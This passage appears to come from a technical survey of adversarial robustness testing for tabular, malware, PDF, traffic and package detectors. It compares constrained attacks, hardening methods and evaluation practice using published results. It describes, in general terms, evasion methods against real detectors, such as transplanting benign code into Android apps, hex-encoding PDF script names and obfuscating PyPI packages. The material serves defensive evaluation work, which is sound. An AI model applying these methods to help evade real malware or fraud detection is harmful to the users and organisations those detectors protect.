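They also report what appears to be the share of malicious apps whose recorded features all occur in a single harmless app. A monotone detector cannot classify both apps in such a pair correctly. The share was 32% with 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all strings, so these pairs probably explain little of the 9.7 points that MalSets still loses. The simple final layer does not seem to be the cause either, since three more flexible monotone versions scored between 36.4% and 38.5%.

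## How weak attacks understate risk under constraints

Increase-only attacks provably fail against a monotone classifier. For most other classifiers, the evidence of robustness is that the attacks tried have failed, and constraints make this evidence harder to interpret. An attack that must keep counts whole, respect formulas and lower the score all at once fails more often, and some of these failures occur because the search is weak, not because the classifier is robust. A constrained test with a poor search algorithm can therefore understate risk, even though it avoids the impossible rows that can make a real-valued test overstate it.

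### More successes in a smaller allowed set

The exact worst-case risk cannot rise when the set of allowed changes shrinks, but the measured success rate can. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) demonstrated this on image classifiers in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* They kept an L1 budget for the total change and added a cap on the change to any single pixel value, tightening it in steps. Any altered image allowed under a cap is also allowed without one.

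One of their attacks, APGD-L1, is a version of PGD for L1 budgets. Against one ImageNet classifier, it succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 of the brightness range, and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. The uncapped risk must be at least 78.75%, because any change allowed under a cap is also allowed without one. The uncapped test therefore missed at least 15 percentage points of risk. Shirian and colleagues attribute such increases to the limited search, since a cap changes the region the algorithm moves through.

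On a second classifier, they repeated the attack up to five times on 700 images. After one run, the success rate was 88.71% without a cap and 92.71% with a cap of 64/255. After five runs, the rates were 92.43% and 94.43%, so the extra search halved the gap. By then, both versions of the attack had succeeded on 643 images, only the capped version on 18, and only the uncapped version on 4. Any change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped risk is at least 665/700, or 95%, which is higher than either measured rate.

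An attack has to enforce the constraint during its search. When Shirian and colleagues ran another attack, FMN-L1, without a cap and clipped its largest changes afterward, it succeeded on 3.83% of images, compared with 91.94% when they enforced the same cap at every step.

The PDF detector shows why clipping does so badly. Suppose an attacker can add ten keywords in total but no more than two of each kind. An attack that ignores the second limit might add /Linearized ten times. Clipping keeps two of these and discards the other eight, while a search that accounts for the limit can use those eight additions for other keywords. FraudBench reports a similar difference on loan data, where projection found thousands of valid label flips and filtering found almost none.

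### Penalties for broken rules: CPGD and CAPGD

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose 2021 framework turns each rule into a penalty, used those penalties in an attack called CPGD (constrained projected gradient descent). Instead of the classifier's error alone, this version of PGD tries to increase

error(x′) − penalty₁(x′) − penalty₂(x′) − …

Evading the classifier and satisfying the constraints can conflict. Suppose a loan applicant has 5 accounts, 4 of them open, and the classifier's error grows with the number of open accounts. Raising that number to 7 helps the attack but breaks the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, which adds a penalty of 2. The search may fail by ending on a row that evades the classifier but still breaks the rule slightly, or on one that satisfies the rule but does not evade.

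*Constrained Adaptive Attack* identifies further weaknesses in CPGD. Its steps shrink on a fixed schedule whether or not the search is making progress, it does not repair rows between steps, and it always starts from the original row. CAPGD, the improved version, makes four changes:

- It starts with a step of twice the budget and checks progress at intervals. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving.
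- It adds momentum, so that each move also depends on the previous one.
- After each step, it recalculates any feature that a formula determines. Penalties still handle the inequalities.
- It runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.

Across four datasets and five kinds of neural network, CAPGD found valid evasions for 6,597 rows on which two other gradient attacks, CPGD and LowProFool, both failed. CPGD succeeded on only 132 rows and LowProFool on 3, and CAPGD also succeeded on all of these.

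### Evolutionary search: MOEVA and CAA

MOEVA, which comes from the same 2021 framework as CPGD, needs no gradients. It is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate rows over many rounds:

1. Create a set of altered copies of the starting row.
2. Give each copy three scores: the classifier's probability for the correct label, the distance from the original, and the total penalty for broken rules.
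3. Keep the copies that offer the best trade-offs among the three scores.
4. Combine and randomly alter these copies to produce the next set, then repeat.

Dyrmishi and colleagues trace MOEVA to CoEVa2, an attack on credit scoring that had a fourth objective, the size of the overdraft the attacker gained. MOEVA omits this objective so that it can work on any tabular dataset. It needs only the classifier's output, so it can also attack tree ensembles.

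*Constrained Adaptive Attack* presents CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. Each method succeeds on some rows where the other fails. In a comparison that also included a graph search based on the work of Kulynych and colleagues, 477 rows were evaded only by CAPGD, 953 only by MOEVA and 5 only by the graph search. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, because CAPGD quickly finds evasions for the easy rows.

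The table gives robust accuracy for some of the networks at an L2 budget of 0.5. The attacks targeted only rows from the class that matters to the defender, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic. If an altered row was invalid, the attack counted as a failure.

| Data and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
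| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Intensive-care patients, TabTransformer | 75.5% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

A tester who used only CPGD would have found no weakness in any of the five networks on the loan data. CAPGD exposed weaknesses in most of them but had no effect on the botnet data, which has 360 constraints. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy on the botnet data to zero.

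Even CAA's results depend on how long it searches. With MOEVA's usual 100 rounds, the RLN network kept 94.0% accuracy on botnet traffic. Its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. The attacker was allowed the same changes throughout, so the 94.0% reflected only the short search. Two other networks, TabTransformer and STG, still resisted after 1,000 rounds, which is better evidence of robustness but not proof.

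### TabularBench and newer scores

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a shared benchmark built on CAA. It covers loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, malware and intensive-care patients, and provides the constraints for each dataset. It ranks more than 200 neural networks, which differ in architecture, in whether their training included attacked rows, and in the synthetic data added to their training sets.

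For networks with standard training, robustness to unconstrained attacks did not predict robustness to constrained ones. Training on attacked rows often made networks much more robust. On the loan data, it raised TabTransformer's accuracy under CAA from 7.9% to 70.3%.

Some of the high scores may reflect the limits of the search. TabularBench lists the RLN network at 94.1% on botnet traffic, close to the score that fell to zero in a longer search. A short search could easily miss evasions on malware too, because the malware table has 24,222 features, compared with 756 in the botnet table. All five networks scored at least 93% on malware, and Simonetto and colleagues call them completely robust. Longer searches on the malware data would help to settle whether they are.

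In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to tree ensembles and to models that learn from example rows. CAPGD cannot attack trees because it needs gradients, so CAA relies entirely on MOEVA for them.

| Model | Loans, no attack | Loans, CAPGD | Loans, CAA | Phishing, no attack | Phishing, CAPGD | Phishing, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
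| Random forest | 64.6% | – | 27.5% | 95.9% | – | 48.3% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | – | 10.3% | 97.4% | – | 16.3% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| STG | 66.0% | 56.1% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 71.5% | 56.9% |

On phishing addresses, TabICL looked more robust than STG under CAPGD but much less robust under CAA. The CAA figures also depend on how long the attack searches. Increasing MOEVA's search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the accuracy of both TabPFNv2 and TabICL on this dataset.

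Djilani and colleagues also tested each model on rows that CAA had altered to evade a different model. On the loan data, the random forest kept 27.5% accuracy when attacked directly, but only 6.5% on rows altered to evade the VIME network. The second attack used less information about the forest but did more damage, probably because VIME has gradients for CAPGD to follow and the forest does not. A test of a tree ensemble should include such transferred rows, which take little extra work once the tester has attacked a neural network on the same data.

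### Mined constraints and solver-based repair: CaFA

CAPGD and MOEVA need someone to write down the rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a three-stage attack, extracts them from the data instead.

A database tool mines the training rows for denial constraints, which are sets of conditions that should never occur together. In a table of bank customers, for example, a customer whom the bank has never contacted cannot have a known result from an earlier campaign. The tool allows exceptions in up to 1% of cases, so that a few faulty records do not hide a real rule.

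The TabPGD attack scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole-number features at every step and picks one valid category at a time. For categories, it sums the gradients from all the steps so far, so small gradients can eventually add up to a switch. An optional stage reduces the number of changes by repeating the attack and freezing the least useful feature each time.

If the row breaks a mined constraint, CaFA repairs it by freeing some of its features and using a solver to fill them in. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. CaFA frees the features with the fewest restrictions first and looks for the smallest number of freed features that allows a valid row. Changing few features makes the repair less likely to undo the evasion.

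An earlier study by Sheatsley and colleagues used a different kind of mined rule and concluded that constraints make models more robust. On phishing data, at most 60.0% of its attacks both evaded the detector and satisfied the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with CaFA on the same dataset, using the same kind of rule as Sheatsley. Even ordinary PGD, with better settings and the repair stage, reached 67.1%. Much of the apparent protection had therefore come from weak attacks, though the comparison does not show exactly how much because the detectors may have differed.

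Against a standard neural network, CaFA also found more valid evasions than CPGD and MOEVA on all three of its datasets. Its advantage depends partly on access to the constraints, since without them it did worse than MOEVA on two of the three datasets against TabNet. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* did not include CaFA because the mining tool could not handle its datasets, so the results there do not show whether CaFA or CAA is stronger. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) has since used CaFA to test another family of models.

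Mined rules can distort the measured risk in either direction. On the bank data, 88.3% of genuine test rows satisfied the chosen rules. The test would treat the other 11.7% as impossible and could miss evasions that resemble them. The rules rejected 75.1% of the rows that Ben-Tov and colleagues had deliberately made invalid. The rest would pass as valid, which could make the measured risk too high.

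### A stronger attack on an Android defence

*PAD* proposes PAD-SMA, an Android defence that combines a malware detector with a second network that flags inputs that look altered, both trained on attacked examples. In earlier tests, it kept more than 83.45% accuracy against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes, which implies that the attacks had a success rate below 16.55%.

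Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested it again with σ-binary, an attack designed for features that are either 0 or 1. The attack aims to change as few features as possible, but a count of changes has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with the sum of δ²/(δ² + σ), where δ is the change to a feature and σ is a small constant. Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a clearly changed one, and varies smoothly in between. The attack lowers this sum and the scores of both networks together.

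Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also round more carefully. Suppose a search suggests raising three absent features to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Ordinary rounding at 0.5 returns all three to 0 and undoes the attack. They instead start from the original row, switch the feature with the largest suggested change, test the result, and continue down the list until the row evades the classifier. When they applied this rounding to the output of the Carlini and Wagner attack, its success rate against PAD-SMA was 36.82%, compared with 8.25% for the next-best rounding method.

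The table gives σ-binary's success rate when the attacker knows about both parts of PAD-SMA. AT-MaxMA is a single detector trained on a mixture of attacks.

| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

PAD-SMA went from stopping most attacks to stopping about one in eighteen. AT-MaxMA was more robust under both limits on the number of changes, so the choice of defence depends on how many changes an attacker can make.

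The new attack accounts for only part of the difference from the earlier tests. An ordinary version of PGD also succeeded against PAD-SMA 79.90% of the time when it had 10,000 steps, settings tuned to each defence and the better rounding. The attacker's knowledge mattered even more. σ-binary succeeded only 3.32% of the time when it ignored the second network, because that network flagged almost all the altered apps.

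The attack can switch features off as well as on, so its results do not measure the risk from an increase-only attacker, who might succeed less often.

### Why flat tree outputs defeat estimated gradients

An attacker who cannot compute a gradient can try to estimate it. ZOO, a black-box attack, raises one feature by a small amount h and divides the resulting change in the classifier's error by h. It repeats this for each feature, then moves the row in the direction given by the estimates.

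ZOO estimates slopes from tiny changes to the input, which fails on trees because their output is flat between cut-offs. Suppose a web address has 10 digits and the nearest cut-off in the ensemble is 12.5. ZOO tests 10.001, reaches the same leaves and gets the same score, so it estimates a slope of zero. A change of 3 would cross the cut-off and might evade the detector, but the estimate does not show this. With almost every estimate at zero, ZOO has no useful direction to follow. Square Attack avoids the problem because it does not estimate slopes. It makes larger random changes to several features at once and keeps those that increase the error.

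*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* compared the two on XGBoost detectors. Its robustness index is the average accuracy over attack budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations per feature, so if the attack has no effect on a detector, the index equals the detector's ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
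| UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On phishing data, XGBoost appeared almost perfectly robust when tested with ZOO, but under Square Attack it was wrong more often than right on average. ZOO did not fail for lack of queries, since with 48 features it made 980 per row at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 also made no difference against XGBoost.

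The choice of attack also changed which model looked safer. A random forest on the same data scored lower than XGBoost under ZOO (0.915) but much higher under Square Attack (0.793). The ranking of the attacks varied too. Against the random forest on UNSW-NB15, ZOO did slightly more damage than HopSkipJump.

The same study found that PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM to a neural network, although PGD is usually the stronger attack. This happened because ten PGD steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget, while FGSM uses the whole budget at once. With steps of 0.10, PGD reduced the index on UNSW-NB15 from 0.761 to 0.674, below FGSM's 0.713.

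None of these attacks enforced whole numbers, valid categories or relations between features. The Square Attack results show that ZOO greatly understated the risk from a real-valued attacker, but the risk from a more restricted attacker could be lower than either test suggests. Each black-box figure comes from a single run on 300 rows, or 120 for HopSkipJump.

### What a trustworthy test reports

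A test report should define the allowed set precisely enough for someone else to check whether a row belongs to it. The definition should list the features the attacker can change, the permitted direction and step size for each, the rules that connect features, and the budget with its measure and scale. The report should also state which real restrictions the test left out, as Nassiri and colleagues do.

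A report should also give the attack's number of steps, restarts and queries, and explain how it handles constraints. The attack's name alone doesn't provide this detail. Nassiri and colleagues borrowed CAPGD's momentum and adaptive steps but left out its repair of constraints, so they avoid calling their attack CAPGD. Repeating the test with several times as much search is a useful check. If the success rate keeps rising, as it did for the RLN network on botnet traffic, the original figure is a poor measure of the model's robustness.

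The share of valid outputs helps explain a low success rate. If 2% of rows evade and 98% of the outputs are invalid, the attack has hardly tested the classifier. The same 2% success rate would be stronger evidence of robustness if all the outputs were valid. An evaluation should report how many rows satisfy every rule and how badly the others fail. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), for example, adds up the squared violations of six rules on loan data. An attack can have a low total on this measure and still produce few rows that a strict data check would accept.

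Several attacks are better than one, especially if they fail for different reasons. For a neural network, a sensible minimum is a gradient attack and an evolutionary or random search, both with constraints enforced during the search. For a tree ensemble, the tester can combine a random search, a search through the trees' cut-offs, and rows crafted to fool a neural network. If the defence has several parts, at least one attack should target all of them together.

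The tester should then count an input as evaded if any attack succeeded on it. Averaging over attacks is misleading, because adding an attack that always fails makes the model look safer. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* reports a standard score that combines all its attacks and a worst-case score that uses only the most effective attack for each goal. The worst-case score is more informative, but it can miss inputs on which only a weaker attack succeeds. Counting input by input includes them, as with the 665 images on which at least one version of APGD-L1 succeeded.

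Reports of robust accuracy should also include the false-positive rate. Djilani and colleagues note that their measure is equivalent to recall, because it covers only the class that the attacker wants to escape. A detector that flagged everything would score 100% on it under any attack.

The report should give an upper limit on the risk as well as the lower limit from the attacks if exact search or a certified bound is available.

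Suppose a detector catches 1,000 malicious flows before any attack. At least one attack succeeds on 280 of them, a solver proves that 650 cannot evade the detector under the constraints, and 70 remain unresolved. The worst-case risk for those 1,000 flows is between 28% and 35%.

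## Whether constrained feature changes predict attacks on real files and traffic

A bound such as 28% to 35% applies to rows of feature values, but an attacker has to send a file, a program or a stream of packets. A row that meets the whole-number and increase-only limits may match no working file, so the test can count attacks that are impossible in practice. It can also miss real attacks, because editing a file may change a feature that the test held fixed.

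### From a file to a row and back

The feature map φ turns a real object z, such as an Android app, into its row x = φ(z). The real objects make up the problem space, and the rows make up the feature space. A feature-space attack chooses a list of changes δ and returns the row x + δ. To use this row, the attacker needs a working object z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ.

The feature map usually has no inverse. Many objects share the same row of features. For example, two PDFs with the same keyword counts can contain quite different text. Other rows match no working object. Suppose a detector records whether an app opens a certain screen, and an attack changes only this feature from 0 to 1. A real app that opens the screen also needs code for the screen and code to prepare the call, and this code usually adds other features.

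Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these additions side-effect features, written η. If T is the attacker's sequence of edits, the row of the edited object is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Suppose a linear detector flags apps that score above 0, and a malicious app scores 0.7. In a feature-space test, adding the screen feature, which has a weight of −0.9, lowers the score to −0.2 and counts as an evasion. But the supporting code adds two more features, with weights of +0.5 and −0.1, so the real app scores 0.2 and the detector still flags it. Different supporting code could have lowered the score further. The same code can also have different side effects in different apps, because an app may already have some of the features.

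For images, the attacker can at least follow the gradient from a network's internal features back to the pixels. The code that turns a file or traffic into a row of features usually has no inverse or gradient, so the attacker has to make an edit, recompute the row and check the result.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if a real attack exists, a feature-space attack also exists, provided that every permitted edit satisfies the feature-space constraints. A proof of robustness in feature space therefore rules out real attacks only if the allowed set contains every feature change that real edits produce, including side effects. The overstatement argument needs the same premise. The edit in the example changed three features, so a test that allowed only one change would have left it out.

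Conversely, a feature-space evasion guarantees a real one if the attacker can produce every allowed δ exactly, without side effects. This much stronger condition holds for someone who can set each pixel of a digital image independently, but rarely for someone editing a program.

### Conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for a problem-space attack and designed an attack on Android detectors to meet them.

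| Condition | Requirement | How the Android attack meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the edits automatically | It only adds code, which it copies from harmless apps |
| Preserved semantics | The object still does what the attacker needs | A condition that is always false keeps the added code from running |
| Plausibility | The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | The added code comes from real apps, with everything it refers to |
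| Robustness to preprocessing | Cleaning the object does not undo the attack | Static analysis cannot easily tell that the condition is always false |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so attackers must rely on tests or on edits designed to preserve behaviour. Plausibility usually needs human judgement. The last condition rules out some simple increase-only attacks. For example, an earlier attack added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, but a defender can detect and remove permissions that the code never uses. The four conditions were still in use in 2026, when *REPLICANT* adopted them.

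The Android attack starts with the 500 features that the detector most strongly associates with harmless apps. For each one, it extracts up to five pieces of code from real apps and inserts each piece into a minimal app to estimate its side effects. It discards pieces whose total effect raises the app's malware score. To disguise a malicious app, it adds the most useful remaining pieces until the predicted score is low enough, then builds the app and checks the result.

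Pierazzi and colleagues tested the attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They targeted DREBIN, a linear SVM with yes-or-no features, and Sec-SVM, a version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Before any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. Every altered app that the software built evaded its target. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-transplanting tool failed, so it overstates how often the prototype would succeed on arbitrary malware. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs that a better tool could avoid.

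The result agrees with what an increase-only test in feature space would predict for a linear detector with negative weights. It agrees less well with a test that limits the number of changed features. Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but the finished apps had overall statistics similar to those of the apps that evaded DREBIN. One piece of code can carry many features, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

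### Training on rows, testing with edited PDFs

A defender may care more about whether training on altered rows stops real attacks than about whether each row is real. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested this on four PDF detectors, all SVMs with curved decision boundaries. SL2013 uses 6,087 yes-or-no features for paths through a document's structure, and Hidost uses 961. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata. One keeps the features' numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

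The real attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF. It keeps a population of 48 variants for up to 20 generations and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated computer that shows whether the malicious behaviour survives. The feature-space attack instead changed the row directly. It looked for a row x′ that minimises

f(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖²

where f is the detector's score and λ sets the price of a change. For yes-or-no features, this attacker could switch any feature on or off.

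Tong and colleagues hardened each detector by attacking it, adding the evading rows to the training data as malicious examples, retraining it and repeating. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious PDFs kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of these files for which EvadeML found no evasion.

| Detector | Original | Trained on feature-space attacks | Same, with conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
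|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Feature-space training worked completely for PDFRate, but 38% of files could still evade SL2013 and 30% could still evade Hidost. Training on EvadeML itself shows that a much better defence was possible for both. With only 100 test files, the difference between 98 and 100 could be chance, but the shortfalls for SL2013 and Hidost are too large for that.

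#### Finding the features that an exploit needs

Tong and colleagues repaired the feature-space attack by fixing what they call conserved features. An attacker cannot change one of these alone without breaking the exploit. They identified them by experiment:

1. Delete each object from a malicious PDF in turn and run the result in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour remains, the corresponding feature is not conserved.
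2. Replace each remaining candidate with an object from a harmless PDF and run the file again. If the behaviour remains, drop this feature too.
3. Combine the results across files. Drop a feature, and any that depend on it, if the number of files that can do without it is at least three times the number that need it.

This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. Some, such as /OpenAction/JS, concern the script that carries the exploit, while others, such as /Pages, also occur in ordinary documents. When Tong and colleagues used statistical selection to train a linear model on only 8 of SL2013's features, just 3 of the selected features were conserved ones.

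Fixing these few features raised SL2013's robustness from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. This is probably because the original feature-space attack could delete the exploit, which often lowers the score most. The detector then had to learn to flag rows with no exploit, and it learned less about disguises that a real attacker could use. Fixing the conserved features also reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary files at low false-positive rates, which fits this explanation.

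Using expert judgment to fix only the features that involve JavaScript raised SL2013's robustness to 100% but Hidost's to just 53%. Tong and colleagues also define conserved features only for yes-or-no columns, so the procedure can show that a script must remain but not how far a count can fall.

#### Attacks that the training did not include

Training a detector on real edits can make it robust to one attack tool but to little else. Tong and colleagues tested detectors against MalGAN, a neural network that adds features to malicious rows. Detectors that resisted EvadeML were in most cases 0% robust to MalGAN, while those trained on feature-space attacks that left conserved features unchanged were 100% robust. MalGAN did not produce actual PDFs, but Tong and colleagues count its attack as realisable because an attacker can add the corresponding objects to a file. An increase-only attack in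 feature space therefore exposed weaknesses that EvadeML had not found.

Another attack showed that a feature considered conserved may still change when someone finds a new edit. The PDF format allows hexadecimal codes in names, so /JS can also be written as /#4a#53. The script still runs, but the software that extracted PDFRate's features no longer counted it. A detector that used only conserved features failed on every file. The yes-or-no version of PDFRate, which was trained with those features held fixed but used all 135 features to classify files, still caught 98%.

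### Cheap training examples in three domains

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* extended the question to text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. For each domain, it trained one model on examples from an unrealistic attack that takes little compute and another on examples from a realistic attack. It then ran the realistic attack against both models.

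For text, the low-compute attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the low-compute attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which keeps related traffic features consistent. For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits program files and checks in a sandbox that they still work. The table gives the percentage of altered examples that each model still classified correctly.

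| Task | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Text, offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Text, news topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware, PGD | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |
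| Windows malware, MOEVA | 76.3 | 75.8 | 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Training on malware rows from MOEVA, the genetic search, did not help even though all of them satisfied the written constraints. Increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

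The study explains the results by comparing the changes that the attacks made. In botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE moved rows in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. On Neris, both changed the number of bytes sent on port 443 more than any other feature. In malware, the similarity to AIMED's changes was only 0.39. AIMED changed many features that describe imported functions, while MOEVA mainly changed the byte frequencies at the end of the row.

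AIMED also changed rows much more than PGD, whose changes stopped growing once its budget reached 0.1. The malware experiment therefore compares small unrealistic changes with large realistic ones, so it does not show how much of the failure came from the lack of realism. The botnet result has a different weakness, because *FENCE* itself alters rows rather than traffic. According to the study, an attacker could always turn those rows into traffic, but the 100% scores come from using one feature-space attack to stop another, not from a test with packets.

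#### The case for and against cheap hardening

The obvious argument for using unrealistic examples is that they are faster to generate. AIMED takes about 45 seconds per example and PGD about 0.002 seconds, so 1,500 examples take roughly 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with PGD. PGD is also available in standard software, while a realistic attack needs someone who understands the file format and, for malware, a secure sandbox. On the botnet data, PGD training preserved ordinary detection slightly better than *FENCE* training did. In the PDF experiments, training on rows could also protect against attacks that training with a single editing tool missed.

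The main argument against hardening a model with feature-space examples is that a defender cannot tell from feature-space tests whether it has worked. A malware detector could become very robust to PGD and remain as easy to evade with edited files as before. The defender therefore still needs some realistic examples, and producing them takes some of the effort that feature-space training was meant to avoid. But testing needs far fewer of them than training, so a sensible approach is to harden the model with feature-space examples and then attack it with a modest number of real files. If a small number of feature-space examples does not help, the three-domain study gives no reason to expect that more of them will.

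A recent experiment on Windows malware supports this caution. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a detector that adapts to new malware each month. PGD evaded it every time, while MalGuise, which edits programs by rerouting function calls through added code, succeeded 13% of the time. Training against PGD cut that attack's success rate to as little as 3.2%, and training against MalGuise cut that attack's rate to 5.1%, but neither gave any protection against the other attack.

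PGD had full access to the model while MalGuise could only query it, so the gap between 100% and 13% does not measure how far feature-space tests overstate risk. The failure to transfer is more informative because Li and colleagues found it in both directions.

Some evaluations now report the two kinds of robustness separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android malware competition with one track for rows with up to 100 changes and another for altered apps. *Q-MALDetect* (2026) gives separate success rates for feature-space attacks and for attacks that take account of whether the program still runs.

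### Malicious Python packages

In *One Detector Fits All* (December 2025), Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues reported a test in which real edits did produce a useful defence. They studied malicious packages on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install software. Their detector relies largely on counts, including how often a package calls each of 215 sensitive functions, but also uses measures such as the entropy of the package's text strings.

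The attack edits source code without changing what the code does. It can encode a web address, split a command into pieces, rename functions, rewrite a function call in an equivalent form or insert useless code. A search that uses only the detector's score chooses among these edits. Some edits lower the call counts by hiding calls, so an increase-only test would leave out part of the attack.

The table gives the percentage of malicious packages that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

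| Detector | Original packages | Edited packages |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog, fixed rules | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Decision tree | 69.1 | 4.6 |
| Random forest | 90.5 | 12.1 |
| XGBoost | 95.3 | 24.3 |
| XGBoost, trained on edited packages | 95.6 | 86.8 |

Montaruli and colleagues got the 86.8% figure by running a new search against the retrained detector rather than reusing old attacks. The search could only make the same kinds of edit as those attacks, so the figure does not cover an attacker who invents another kind.

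They also ran the detectors on 122,398 releases uploaded to PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. The ordinary version found 242 of the 354 malicious releases, and the version trained on edited packages found 246. The latter found six more packages whose code was obfuscated, or disguised in ways like those in the attack, but two fewer whose code was not. Only 26% of the malicious packages that either version found were obfuscated, which limited how much the training could help.

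The gain of four is weak evidence by itself, because Montaruli and colleagues tried ten proportions of edited packages on these same releases and chose the best. The other nine all did worse than the ordinary detector. With every edited package included, the hardened detector found only 146. A later set of 91,949 releases, from spring 2025, gives a fairer comparison. After both versions had also trained on the earlier releases, the ordinary one found 167 of 216 malicious releases and the hardened one found 180.

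Malicious packages were also harder to detect among real uploads than in the laboratory data. At about the same false-positive rate, the ordinary detector caught 95% of unaltered malicious packages in the laboratory but only 68% in the 80-day test. A robustness score from an old collection of files can therefore be wrong for current files, even if every attack in the test produces working code.

### When a valid evasion does not pay

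An attacker may be able to evade a detector with a real file or payment and still have no reason to do so. The spending limits that Kireev and colleagues propose follow from the utility of an attack, which is the gain from the altered item minus the cost of altering it:

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

In an experiment on online payments, the cost of disguising the device was set at $0.10 and the cost of a new email address at $0.20. A different type of payment card costs about $20, an estimate based on prices in illegal markets. The gain was defined as the amount of the payment.

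Suppose a detector flags a fraudulent $15 payment that would pass only with a new type of card. The altered payment is valid and evades the detector, but the fraudster loses $5.

| Payment | Change that evades the detector | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | new card type | $20 | −$5 |
| $15 | new email address | $0.20 | $14.80 |
| $200 | new card type | $20 | $180 |

Each evasion changes one feature, so all three have an L0 distance of 1. A worst-case risk that counts every evadable payment would include the payment in the first row, although a fraudster who wants a profit would not send it.

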